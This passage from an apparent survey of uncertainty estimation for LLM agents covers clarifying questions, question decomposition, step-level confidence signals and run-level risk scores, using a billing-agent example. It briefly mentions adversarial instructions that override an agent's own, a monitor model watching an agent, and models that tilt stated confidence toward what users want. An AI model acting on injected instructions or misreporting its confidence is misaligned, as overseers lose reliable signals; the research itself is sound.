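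The researchers then had a model review 920 runs in which an agent asked a simulated user at least one question. On average across five models, 41% of these runs contained a targeting error, meaning the agent missed a critical gap, concentrated on a less important kind of information, or asked for something it could have worked out or found itself. Among failed runs, the figure was 58%. Poor questions may have caused some of these failures, but harder tasks could also lead to both poor questions and failure.

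Among runs in which the agent asked at least one question, the reviewing model judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% and Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%. On software repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs, even though the agents' instructions warned them that the task might lack critical information and pointed them to the tool for asking. Agents without such a warning would probably notice missing information less often.

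Writing a plan first did little to improve the agent's questions. Pu and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 working as usual on the office tasks with a version required to plan explicitly. On tasks with a critical gap, planning raised the share of runs in which the agent asked a question only from 74% to 77%. On tasks where the missing information was harmless, it raised the share from 58% to 88%, but this increase is uncertain because there were only 15 such tasks. With a simulated user available, the planning version solved 18.4% of the critical tasks, compared with 17.5% for the usual version. These results suggest that listing subgoals makes an agent ask more without making it better at choosing what to ask. That choice depends on marking where each piece of information comes from and ranking the gaps.

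### Splitting a question into sub-questions

Researchers have studied this kind of test most closely in question answering, where each sub-question has a short, checkable answer. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) gives the example of asking where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed a band. A system must first find that *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, then that his band formed in Toronto, and finally where the buses leave from there. A search for the whole question returns passages about greyhound dogs. On questions that need three linked facts, a single search found all the necessary passages 7% of the time, while methods that alternate between searching and reasoning found them 19% to 41% of the time.

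Self-Ask, a prompting method from 2022, had a model write follow-up questions and answer each one before answering the main question. FLARE, from 2023, used the model's uncertainty to decide when to search. The model drafted its next sentence, and if it had given any word in the draft a low probability, the system looked up the subject and rewrote the sentence.

*D2F-ReAG* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole sub-questions. The system retrieves three passages and writes out its reasoning for the main question. A language model then scores this reasoning from 0 to 10 for grounding in the passages, logic and completeness. If the score is above 7, the system answers immediately. Otherwise it splits the question into parts, answers them in order and scores each in the same way. It further splits any part that scores 7 or below. It uses each reliable answer to fill in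 missing names in related sub-questions and, where relevant, to revise the reasoning for the main question. It stops as soon as the main reasoning scores above 7.

On one set of 1,000 questions, the system achieved these results with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

| | Correct answers | Average time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered without splitting | 71.0% | 9.5 seconds | 2,267 |
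| Answered after splitting | 65.0% | 73.5 seconds | 13,321 |
| All questions | 68.9% | 32.4 seconds | 6,057 |

Going by the averages, the system split about 35% of the questions. Those took nearly six times as many tokens as the rest, so splitting only some questions saved many tokens. An earlier method, LogicRAG, answered 62.6% correctly with about 2,000 tokens per question. On the two other question sets, the system beat LogicRAG by only about one point. Li and colleagues reported their best scores across runs, so the typical advantage may be smaller.

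The reliability score also missed errors. When the system judged its reasoning reliable, it answered the question without splitting it, and 29% of those answers were wrong. An agent that trusted such a score would not check them.

An agent also needs to keep track of what it has already established. In one of Kang and Li's examples, a system that kept its whole history in the prompt had retrieved every necessary passage and stated that the band was based in Toronto. It then followed a passage about Greyhound buses in Philadelphia and gave the Philadelphia terminal as its answer. Their own system, DeFT-RAG, keeps each sub-question and its answer in a short table and updates it by fixed rules. A small model trained for this then judges whether the table holds enough facts to answer the main question. DeFT-RAG was more accurate than 13 other systems on three benchmarks. A billing agent could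 keep a similar table of the items it needs and their sources, so that it doesn't treat an assumed tax rate as established twenty steps later.

### Where the test fails

Testing each subgoal can't correct a wrong decomposition. Kang and Li describe a system that had to name the owner of the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. It looked up the label of the theme's composer instead, so it found the owner of the wrong label. A plan like this can fail even when every sub-question has a correct, well-supported answer. DeFT-RAG lowers this risk by writing each sub-question only after it has answered the previous one, so it never has to plan around a name it hasn't found yet. That wouldn't help a billing agent that wrongly believes the region had a single tax rate, when the rate depended on the product. The agent would look up one rate, find a genuine record of it and move on.

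The agent may also fail to list something it needs to know. In an AgentAbstain task, agents had to reconcile heart-rate data with location records and a log of symptoms. The location records showed a person on foot at two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the ten models recognized that this was impossible, and some relied on a verification tool that checked only whether the times matched. In the billing job, the finance department may already have refunded some customers by hand. If the agent doesn't list earlier refunds, it will correct those invoices a second time, and no tool will report a missing field. Someone in finance could spot the omission by reading the agent's list of needs, which is much shorter than the record of the whole run.

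The hardest case is a false memory the agent is sure of, because an agent that tests only what it doubts will skip it. LHAW offers indirect evidence of this danger. When Pu and colleagues deleted information from office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of them. When they replaced the information with vague wording such as "an appropriate color", the figure fell to 19.2%. They found that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions when the wording was vague, whereas an obvious gap gave them a chance to notice that something was missing.

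An agent can also fill the gap with a remembered tax rate. It may be rightly confident that it knows the region's current rate, but apply that rate to invoices from two years ago. The agent should therefore look up any remembered figure that will reach the live database, however confident it is.

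## Signals of doubt at a single step

An agent can measure its doubt about each action as it acts, using the probabilities the model assigned to the action's words, the agent's own statement of confidence, agreement among several attempts at the same action, or activity inside the model. The table compares these four families of measures, with requirements consistent with those that Lin and colleagues list.

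| Signal | Input | Output | Extra cost per step | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token in the action | Likelihood or entropy | Almost none | Token probabilities | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about content |
| Stated confidence | The context and a question about confidence | A number or phrase | A few tokens or one short call | Text only | Overconfidence |
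| Resampling | Several attempts at the same action | Share that agree, or entropy | One generation per sample | Text only | Every sample repeats the same mistake |
| Probe | Activations inside the model | Probability of error | Almost none after training | Model internals and labelled steps | Unreliable in situations unlike its training data |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an action gives the model's probability of writing exactly that action. A checker can also average the token probabilities or use only the lowest one.

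The choice of how to combine token probabilities matters because a tool call is mostly fixed syntax. Suppose the billing agent writes a call of 20 tokens. It is certain of 19 and gives a probability of 0.60 to the one that holds the tax rate. The average is 0.98, which looks safe, but the product and the minimum are both 0.60.

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, found this pattern in eight small open models. The average token probability was 0.97 in function calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to factual questions. In one wrong call, a model added a year that didn't belong there, yet it gave most tokens a probability near 1, and some of the remaining uncertainty was about which kind of quotation mark to use. The researchers therefore tried multiplying the probabilities of only the tokens that determine what the call does, such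 as the function, the parameters and their values. This barely improved how well the product separated right calls from wrong ones (the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78), but it reduced the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091.

A score of this quality is still useful. On requests that needed several calls and a choice among functions, withholding the 30% of responses with the highest doubt scores raised accuracy on the rest from 79% to 86%.

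Many providers don't supply the probabilities, so *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested only open-weight models. Even a provider that supplies them for ordinary text may not do so for tool calls. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) had agents write their actions as plain text to make the probabilities visible, but most deployed agents use a built-in tool-calling interface.

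Token probabilities also can't show doubt about an action the agent leaves out. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, labelled 4,147 agent steps. In 311 of them, the agent failed to make a necessary tool call, so there were no call tokens to score. The same would be true if a billing agent never looked up the old tax rate.

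### Confidence the agent states

Any model that produces text can state a probability for each action. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its proposed action or finished work is correct and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This requires access to token probabilities.

Stated confidence is usually too high. Lin and colleagues report that models favour high, round numbers and hedge less than people do, and that training with reward models may reinforce the habit. A model may also adjust its confidence to what the user seems to want. Because the number is itself generated text, it can be right on average and still say little about the particular step. (Training can improve stated confidence, as a later section explains.)

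Long tasks may make the problem worse. Oh and colleagues argue that an agent's stated confidence becomes more inflated as its context fills with noisy tool results.

### Agreement among resampled actions

Models choose tokens partly at random, so a checker can ask for the same action several times without carrying any of the attempts out. If the attempts agree, the model has a settled choice. Entropy measures how far they disagree:

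H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, and the result is in bits. It is 0 when all samples agree, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of groups, when the samples split evenly.

Suppose the checker draws ten samples at each of two steps in the billing job. At the invoice search, nine samples return the same invoices and one returns a different set. At the tax-rate step, six samples give 8%, two give 7% and two give 9%.

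| Step | Shares | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoices | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 | 0.47 bits |
| Find the tax rate | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.737 + 2 × 0.2 × 2.322 | 1.37 bits |

The tax rate has almost three times the entropy of the other step, so it is the step to check. A simpler measure of confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. This is 0.6 for the tax rate and 0.9 for the other step, so it ranks them in the same order.

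Drawing ten samples at each of 100 steps requires 1,000 generations, and Oh and colleagues consider this prohibitive for long tasks. The extra samples may also add little. Ye and colleagues drew ten samples per request, and their best entropy score from exact matching had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the product of token probabilities from a single pass. The samples formed only 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for factual questions. When a model gives nearly all its probability to one call, most samples are copies of that call, whether it is right or wrong.

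### When two actions count as the same

The entropy depends on how the checker groups the samples. Suppose all ten invoice searches are database queries with slightly different wording. If the checker groups them by exact text, every query forms its own group and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 3.32 bits. The invoice search would then look far more doubtful than the tax rate, even though nine of the ten queries return the same invoices.

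Semantic entropy solves this problem for answers in ordinary language by grouping samples that mean the same thing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the method as putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "The rate was 8%" and "The region charged eight percent" entail each other, so they count as one answer.

Entailment is a poor test for actions because actions matter for their effects. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while identical calls may give different results if the environment has changed between them. Whether two clicks on a website are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to do. Small differences in text can also be dangerous. A command that corrects invoices dated before 1 July may differ from one that corrects those dated after it only by having "<" instead of ">".

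Ye and colleagues found that grouping function calls by entailment worked much worse than requiring identical text. Comparing the calls' syntax trees, which ignores spacing and the order of named arguments, raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.74. But this comparison can't detect when two queries with different structures select the same invoices.

The checker must also decide how much detail to compare. *GraphACM* (2026) compared matching actions by name alone with matching them by name and arguments. Including the arguments raised the average AUROC from 0.794 to 0.811, but the benefit depended on the tools. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of the steps, and the destination carried most of the information. For one model in ALFWorld, including arguments raised the AUROC from 0.807 to 0.907. In AppWorld, where agents chose among some 200 functions with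 distinctive names, matching by name alone did slightly better. In the billing job, matching by name would miss the problem, because all ten samples call the same function and differ only in the rate.

If a copy of the environment is available, a checker can run each sampled action on a fresh copy and group the actions that leave the same data behind. τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, uses a similar comparison to grade many of its tasks. If no copy exists, another model can judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. When Bouchard and Chauhan tested such a judge against database states, 88% of the pairs it called equivalent were equivalent, and it found 93% of the equivalent pairs.

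### Probes that read internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether an action is wrong. To train one, researchers collect tool calls, label each as right or wrong, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a weight wᵢ for each activation zᵢ, so that

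probability of error = σ(Σ wᵢzᵢ + b),

where b is a constant and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Using the trained probe takes one small calculation per step.

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting incorrect tool calls on 18 open models, with 750 requests for each. For most models with reliable tool use, the probes' AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers. A baseline using average token probabilities reached 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. The errors included wrong but plausible argument values, which software that checks only a call's format would miss. Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected others, often with an AUROC above 0.75, so they seem to have learned something general about incorrect calls. But each request was a single turn with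 clean tool definitions, unlike most steps in a long task.

Bhandari and Lingthep compared probes with other signals on multi-step tasks. Their resampling method drew four attempts at each step and compared function names, arguments and the order of calls. Without an attack on the agent, the AUROCs for detecting wrong calls were:

| Model | Probe | Token entropy | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.650 |
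| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.677 |

Token entropy here is the spread of the model's probabilities at each token, averaged over the call. It scored higher than the probe on all three models, although none of the differences was significant in the main test. The probes might have done better with more training data, since they had only about 340 training steps per model, or with a different layer. They used the final layer, while Yeats and colleagues got better results from middle and late layers. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to build a probe where token entropy is already available.

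The probes, which Bhandari and Lingthep had trained only on ordinary runs, also became less reliable when conditions changed. In a test with adversarial instructions meant to override the agent's own, the AUROC of the Qwen2.5-14B probe fell to 0.431, worse than chance, while token entropy still scored 0.758.

### From single answers to agents

Researchers developed most of these signals for single answers, and Oh and colleagues identify four difficulties in using them for agents. First, the weaknesses of each family of signals grow with the length of the task. For example, token probabilities become less informative in long free-form text.

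Another difficulty is that much of a trajectory comes from users and tools. An agent's model can assign a likelihood to a user's message, but that likelihood doesn't measure how reliable the message is. On τ²-bench, the likelihoods that the agent's model assigned to user messages differed markedly from those assigned by the model that wrote them.

Interaction also removes doubt. If the billing agent is unsure of the rate and then gets it from the finance department, its early doubt no longer matters, but an average over the run still counts it. Finally, few benchmarks test whether a signal found the right step. Of the 44 that Oh and colleagues surveyed, only four evaluated every turn.

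In their own measurements on τ²-bench, they therefore used the outcome of the whole task. They averaged each signal over the run and calculated how well that average separated successful runs from failed ones.

| AUROC for the whole task | Token likelihood | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
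| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Most of these figures are not far above chance, and two are below it. Kimi-K2.5's telecom results are also uncertain because it succeeded on 96.5% of those tasks, leaving few failures to detect.

In August 2026 Bouchard and Chauhan made a broader comparison, with five models on four multi-turn tool-use datasets: the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Each agent did every task once, then three more times with added randomness. The researchers tested three families of scorer, based on token probabilities, the model's assessment of its own run, and agreement between the main run and the repeats. They measured agreement in three ways.

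| Scorer | Extra runs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement between closing messages | 3 | 0.603 |
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0.705 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by a model | 3 | 0.686 |

These averages are inflated because they use the best version of each scorer for each model and dataset, chosen after the results were known. The token-probability scorers benefit most because they had the most versions.

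Token probabilities transferred poorly. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging one score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23. Nobody could have known in advance which version to trust. On the three customer-service datasets, even the best token score for each case averaged 0.62, while counting the agent's turns and treating shorter runs as more likely to succeed averaged about 0.66.

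P(True), a form of self-assessment, transferred well to the function-calling tasks, where it scored between 0.75 and 0.85, but badly to the airline tasks, where it scored between 0.23 and 0.66. It needs only one extra call, so it is a reasonable starting point where someone has tested it on similar work.

Agreement transferred best when it compared the agents' actions. Comparing their closing messages, the nearest equivalent to comparing single answers, had the lowest average. Agreement between actions can still mislead, because an agent may repeat the same failing plan. Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks in all four attempts, and its action sequences were about as similar on those tasks as on the ones it sometimes solved.

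Bouchard and Chauhan also tried resampling only the next action, which is closer to a test of a single step. At each of 647 points in GPT-4o mini's airline runs, they drew five alternatives without carrying them out. The best resulting score predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.588. The test was small, with 12 successes in 50 tasks. It also compared only the names of actions, not their arguments, so it would have missed the split among three tax rates.

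Signals that predict whether a run will fail may also be poor at finding the step that needs help. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) calculated 14 token-based signals at every step of 1,864 runs. They then replayed each run, intervening at one step at a time, to measure where help changed the result. The signals that best identified failing runs were not the best at ranking steps by how much help would improve the result. P(True) was among the weakest at predicting failure but the most consistent at identifying where help worked. Even so, the typical correlation between its ranking of the steps and the benefit of one kind of help was only 0.15. The step where help works best may not be the step that went wrong.

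### Doubt about an action and doubt about a fact

Disagreement among samples may mean that the agent lacks knowledge or that several actions would work. Oh and colleagues list distinguishing the two as an open problem, because the entropy is the same in both cases. If half of the billing agent's samples look up the tax rate in the official schedule and half ask the finance department, the entropy is 1 bit, although both actions are sensible. If the samples instead split among three tax rates, at most one rate can be right.

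An agent that recognizes it lacks a fact can also be sure that it should look the fact up. If all ten samples look up the old rate, the action has zero entropy and the agent is behaving correctly. A checker can separate doubt about the fact from doubt about the action by asking the factual question on its own ("What was the region's rate two years ago?") and grouping the answers by meaning.

| Doubt about the fact | Next action | What the checker should do |
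|---|---|---|
| High | Look up the rate | Let the agent continue |
| High | Write totals with a remembered rate | Stop the action |
| Low | Split between two valid sources | Accept either |

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a simple probe could predict from a model's activations whether the model needed a tool, even when the model then acted as if it didn't. Lin and colleagues describe research showing that an agent's confidence about whether to call a tool can be too high while its confidence in its final answer is too low, or the reverse, so a single correction can't fix both.

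A step can also contain several decisions. In the thesis proposal *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, Mao (2026) suggests separate confidence scores for the plan, the choice of tool and the arguments. The billing agent would then show high confidence in using the tax calculator and low confidence in the rate it enters, so a supervisor would know to look up the rate.

### What the model alone cannot show

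All four families measure something about the model, so they can miss errors in what the model has read or learned. Suppose the company's tax table is out of date, and the agent queries it correctly but gets 7% when the right rate is 8%. All ten samples then use 7%, as would any further samples, so the entropy is zero, and the token probabilities are close to 1. Lin and colleagues note more generally that uncertainty from tools and environments lies outside the model's parameters, so methods that examine only the model can't remove it.

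A firmly held false belief, such as the assumption that today's rate also applied two years ago, looks the same. A probe might detect some such errors if its training data included similar ones, but it can't reveal a change in tax law that neither the model nor the training data contains.

Mao notes that a confidently wrong action can produce a misleading result, which then makes the agent look more certain at the next step. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one part of a system may also pass a short final answer to later parts without the doubts about the search or evidence behind it. For example, if the step that recomputes the invoices receives only "8%", it lacks the information that four samples in ten chose a different rate. The agent should therefore record its confidence in each item on its list of needed items and their sources. It still has to compare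 the tax table with an independent record to discover that the table itself is out of date.

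## Combining step confidence over a whole run

Multiplying the confidences of a run's steps, as in the first section's billing example, gives the correct confidence for the whole run if the steps succeed or fail independently. If they don't, the product can be badly wrong even when every step confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Lin and colleagues use an imaginary two-step agent to show that calibrated step confidences don't determine the probability that the whole run succeeds. Both steps depend on the same toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that states 0.5 for each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25. But the true probability that both steps succeed is 0.5 if they both succeed on heads, and 0 if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

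For two steps that succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If both probabilities are 0.9 and ρ is 0.5, the result is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, while the plain product is 0.81. When one mistake leads to others, ρ is positive and the product is too low, because the same number of errors falls on fewer runs.

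With more than two steps, pairwise correlations no longer determine the task's chance of success, but it still has simple limits. A task can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest step, and its chance of failure can't exceed the sum of the steps' chances of failure. In the billing job, these limits put the chance of success between 0.52 and 0.60, so assuming independence makes little difference. Dependence matters most when the risk is spread over many steps. Six steps at 0.906 each have the same product as the billing job, 0.55, but their limits are 0.44 and 0.91.

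An exact product does exist. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that all steps succeed is

P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × P(step 3 right, given steps 1 and 2 right) × …

If two steps each have a 0.9 chance of being right, and the second is right 95% of the time when the first was right, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Conditional probabilities like this 95% are hard to estimate because they require runs that are still free of errors. If 5% of those runs go wrong at each step, only about 77 of 1,000 remain after 50 steps.

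Lin and colleagues also derive how far the conditional probability q at a step lies from the ordinary probability p:

q − p = ρ√(p(1 − p))√((1 − R)/R)

Here R is the chance that all earlier steps were right, and ρ is the correlation between that event and the current step being right. Suppose p is 0.9 and ρ is 0.1. Then q is 0.91 when 90% of runs are still free of errors, but 0.99 when only 10% are. A weak correlation can therefore make a large difference late in a long run.

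They measured this in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, where a planner can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. They counted a step as right if it did not increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.49, but the measured chance of 20 steps without an error was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27.

Overconfidence makes the product too high. If an agent states 0.95 for steps that are right 90% of the time, the product over 20 steps is 0.36 instead of 0.12. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, and calibration errors grew from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one set of chains where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence shifted the product by 0.47 and dependence by only 0.05. A simple model trained on the same step confidences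 and the results of other chains removed most of the error, even though it ignored dependence. For short runs, correcting the step confidences may therefore help more than modelling how the steps are related.

### What counts as a right step

All these calculations depend on a rule for labelling steps right or wrong. The billing example uses the local goal, under which a step is right if it does its own job. Lin and colleagues contrast this with a survival rule, under which a step is right if the task can still succeed afterwards. The survival rule removes the paradox in the second coin example because it counts the first step as wrong if that step does its job but makes the second step's failure inevitable.

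The two rules can locate the problem at different steps. Suppose the billing agent uses the wrong tax rate, writes the wrong totals to the live database and emails the customers. Under the local rule, the wrong step is the one that supplied the rate, and that is the step to correct. Under the survival rule, that step is still right, because the agent could later look up the correct rate and recompute the totals. The first wrong step is instead the one after which the agent can no longer recover, which is the live write if nobody can reverse it and otherwise the emails.

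A checker can often apply the local rule by looking at the step and its result. Applying the survival rule during a run is as hard as forecasting the outcome of the task, because the rule depends on what could still happen. But multiplying the local rule's results assumes that a wrong step ruins the task, and agents sometimes repair their mistakes.

### Carrying doubt from step to step

Several methods replace the product with a risk score that takes account of how steps relate to each other. The simplest change is to give some steps more weight. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainty Uᵢ of each step with a weight Wᵢ:

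risk = √((1/N) Σ(WᵢUᵢ)²),

where N is the number of steps. Squaring gives large values more influence than they would have in a plain average. If three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and equal weights of 1, the risk is 0.38. Doubling the weight of the middle step raises it to 0.71, but doubling the weight of the first step raises it only to 0.43.

The weights are meant to reflect how far the agent has strayed. At each step, a small language model measures the distance between the question and everything the agent has thought, done and read, and the distance between the latest action and its result. Steps with larger distances get more weight. In the full version, a hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from measurements, uses the distances to estimate whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course. It learns to do this from steps that people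 have labelled.

The researchers tested SAUP with three models on three sets of questions. The table shows AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| How the score uses the steps | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Final step only | 0.626 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.668 |
| More weight on later steps | 0.687 |
| Weights from the two distances | 0.726 |
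| Weights from the hidden Markov model | 0.735 |

Most of the gain from weighting comes from the distances, which need no labelled runs. In the 2024 tests, the improvement over the best final-step method varied widely. The largest was 19 points, for Llama 3 8B on questions that require implicit reasoning, but for GPT-4o on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, it was less than one point. *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, reports improvements of up to 20%.

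SAUP would probably give the billing agent's tax-rate step little extra weight. A search for the region's rate is close to the task, and an outdated rate is a plausible result of that search, so both distances would be small.

Another approach is to ask where a step's uncertainty comes from. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide it into the step's own uncertainty and the uncertainty it inherits from earlier decisions:

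H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the decision at step t and H is entropy. The last term, called mutual information, is how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces the uncertainty about this one.

In the billing job, the ten sampled tax rates had an entropy of 1.37 bits. Once the agent has chosen a rate, the new totals follow by arithmetic, so the recalculation adds no uncertainty. But each possible rate leads to different totals, so the totals also have an entropy of 1.37 bits. Resampling only the recalculation would miss the uncertainty from the rate and make the step look safe.

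Measuring exactly how much uncertainty a step inherits would require exploring every combination of earlier decisions. UProp instead samples ten complete runs. At each step of a run, it samples ten possible decisions and follows one of them. It estimates how much uncertainty the step passes on from how much the sampled decisions differ from the one followed. If all ten are the same, the estimate is zero.

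Duan and colleagues compared UProp with seven single-step methods, each averaged over the run. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp's average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best of the other methods. On the same implicit-reasoning questions from StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part of UProp lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by about five points on average, and removing each step's own part lowered it by about three.

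After the first few steps, inherited uncertainty made up most of the total, partly because the estimate adds a term for every earlier step. It does this whether or not the later step uses the earlier result, so in the billing job, the choice of language for the emails would inherit as much doubt about the tax rate as the recalculated totals. UProp also compares decisions by the similarity of their text, so it would treat rates of 7% and 8% as almost identical.

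Combining confidence over a run also requires deciding which earlier steps' uncertainty should carry over to later ones. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RUPA, a method that represents a run as a graph. Its nodes are user messages, actions and tool results, and its links connect each event to earlier ones that seem related to it. Six types of link show that a step follows directly from the one before, responds to the latest message or observation, repeats an earlier action, continues a line of reasoning, explores an alternative to it or reacts to an error. A seventh type compares the step with the original goal.

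The risk at a step is its own uncertainty plus the risk that reaches it through these links. A link's weight starts at 0.95 for repetition and 0.35 for simple succession, and shrinks by a fifth with each further step of distance. A link to the same action three steps back therefore has a weight of 0.95 × 0.8² = 0.61, more than the 0.35 for simple succession from the previous step. These figures leave out a further factor for how informative each type of link is. By default, links reach back over a window of only five steps. Risk from older steps reaches the current one through chains of links or through a fading average of all earlier steps. RUPA also assigns risk to failed calls, empty results and conflicting feedback, so it captures some of the uncertainty from tools.

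Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with SAUP and UProp on the same runs of customer service, command-line and general research tasks. The table gives whole-task AUROCs, averaged over the three benchmarks, for the lowest- and highest-scoring models and for all six models together.

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma 4 31B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.492 | 0.806 | 0.636 |
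| UProp | 0.567 | 0.836 | 0.663 |
| SAUP | 0.520 | 0.842 | 0.666 |
| RUPA | 0.577 | 0.861 | 0.706 |

RUPA had the highest average for every model, but scores varied much more between models than between methods. Even the best method is of little use with GPT-OSS-120B. RUPA also did not score highest on every test. On customer service with that model, UProp scored 0.716 and RUPA 0.577.

The links themselves seem to matter. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random links reduced the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about as much as removing the graph did. But RUPA finds its links through similar text and other cues, without tracing which values a step used. It could miss the link between an email that quotes a wrong total and the search that produced the tax rate, because the two may have little text in common.

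### How early a run shows that it will fail

A score for a finished run comes too late to stop the agent. *Last Step Matters* measured how early in a run confidence scores become useful. It tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on questions from the research benchmarks BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH (its Chinese counterpart) and Humanity's Last Exam. Answering a question took 14 to 32 steps on average. Each model tried every question eight times and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with every search or page visit.

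The confidence stated at the last step predicted well whether a run would succeed, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and even at 90% of the way all were below 0.70. Taking the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that used five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. The agents were also overconfident halfway through, when their mean confidence was 77% but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

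*Last Step Matters* attributes the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches while it changed direction twice. It then found the right person, and its confidence rose to 95%. A supervisor who stopped any run whose confidence fell below 60% would have ended this one before it succeeded.

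The researchers searched the records for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found changes of direction in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The search missed about a quarter of the changes that people found by hand. Confidence had little relation to the final result before the last change of direction and a much stronger one afterwards. On hard BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.7's confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 just before the last change and 0.74 five steps after it. The rise was similar on medium and easy questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

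This evidence is suggestive, but the steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, so confidence might improve simply because the agent has gathered more evidence. The early signal was also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where the search for phrases found a change of direction in only 37% of runs.

Coding gave a different result. The researchers had three of the models work on 89 command-line tasks from TerminalBench 2.0.

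| AUROC of stated confidence | Research, halfway | Research, end | Coding, halfway | Coding, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The proposed reason is that a search has no lasting effects, while a command can change files that later steps depend on, so a coding agent can't abandon its earlier work as easily. Coding runs did contain fewer changes of direction, about two on average, although other differences between the tasks could also explain the result. The billing job is closer to coding in this respect, because later steps use the results of earlier ones and the live write changes lasting records.

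A second model that monitors the agent's actions may give an earlier warning. When GLM-5.1 checked GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for repeated failed searches, its halfway judgement had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end of the run, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with the monitor's 0.81. Ma and colleagues also found that RUPA gave better warnings than the methods they compared it with when all of them were given only the first part of a run.

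### Reflecting during the run or restarting afterwards

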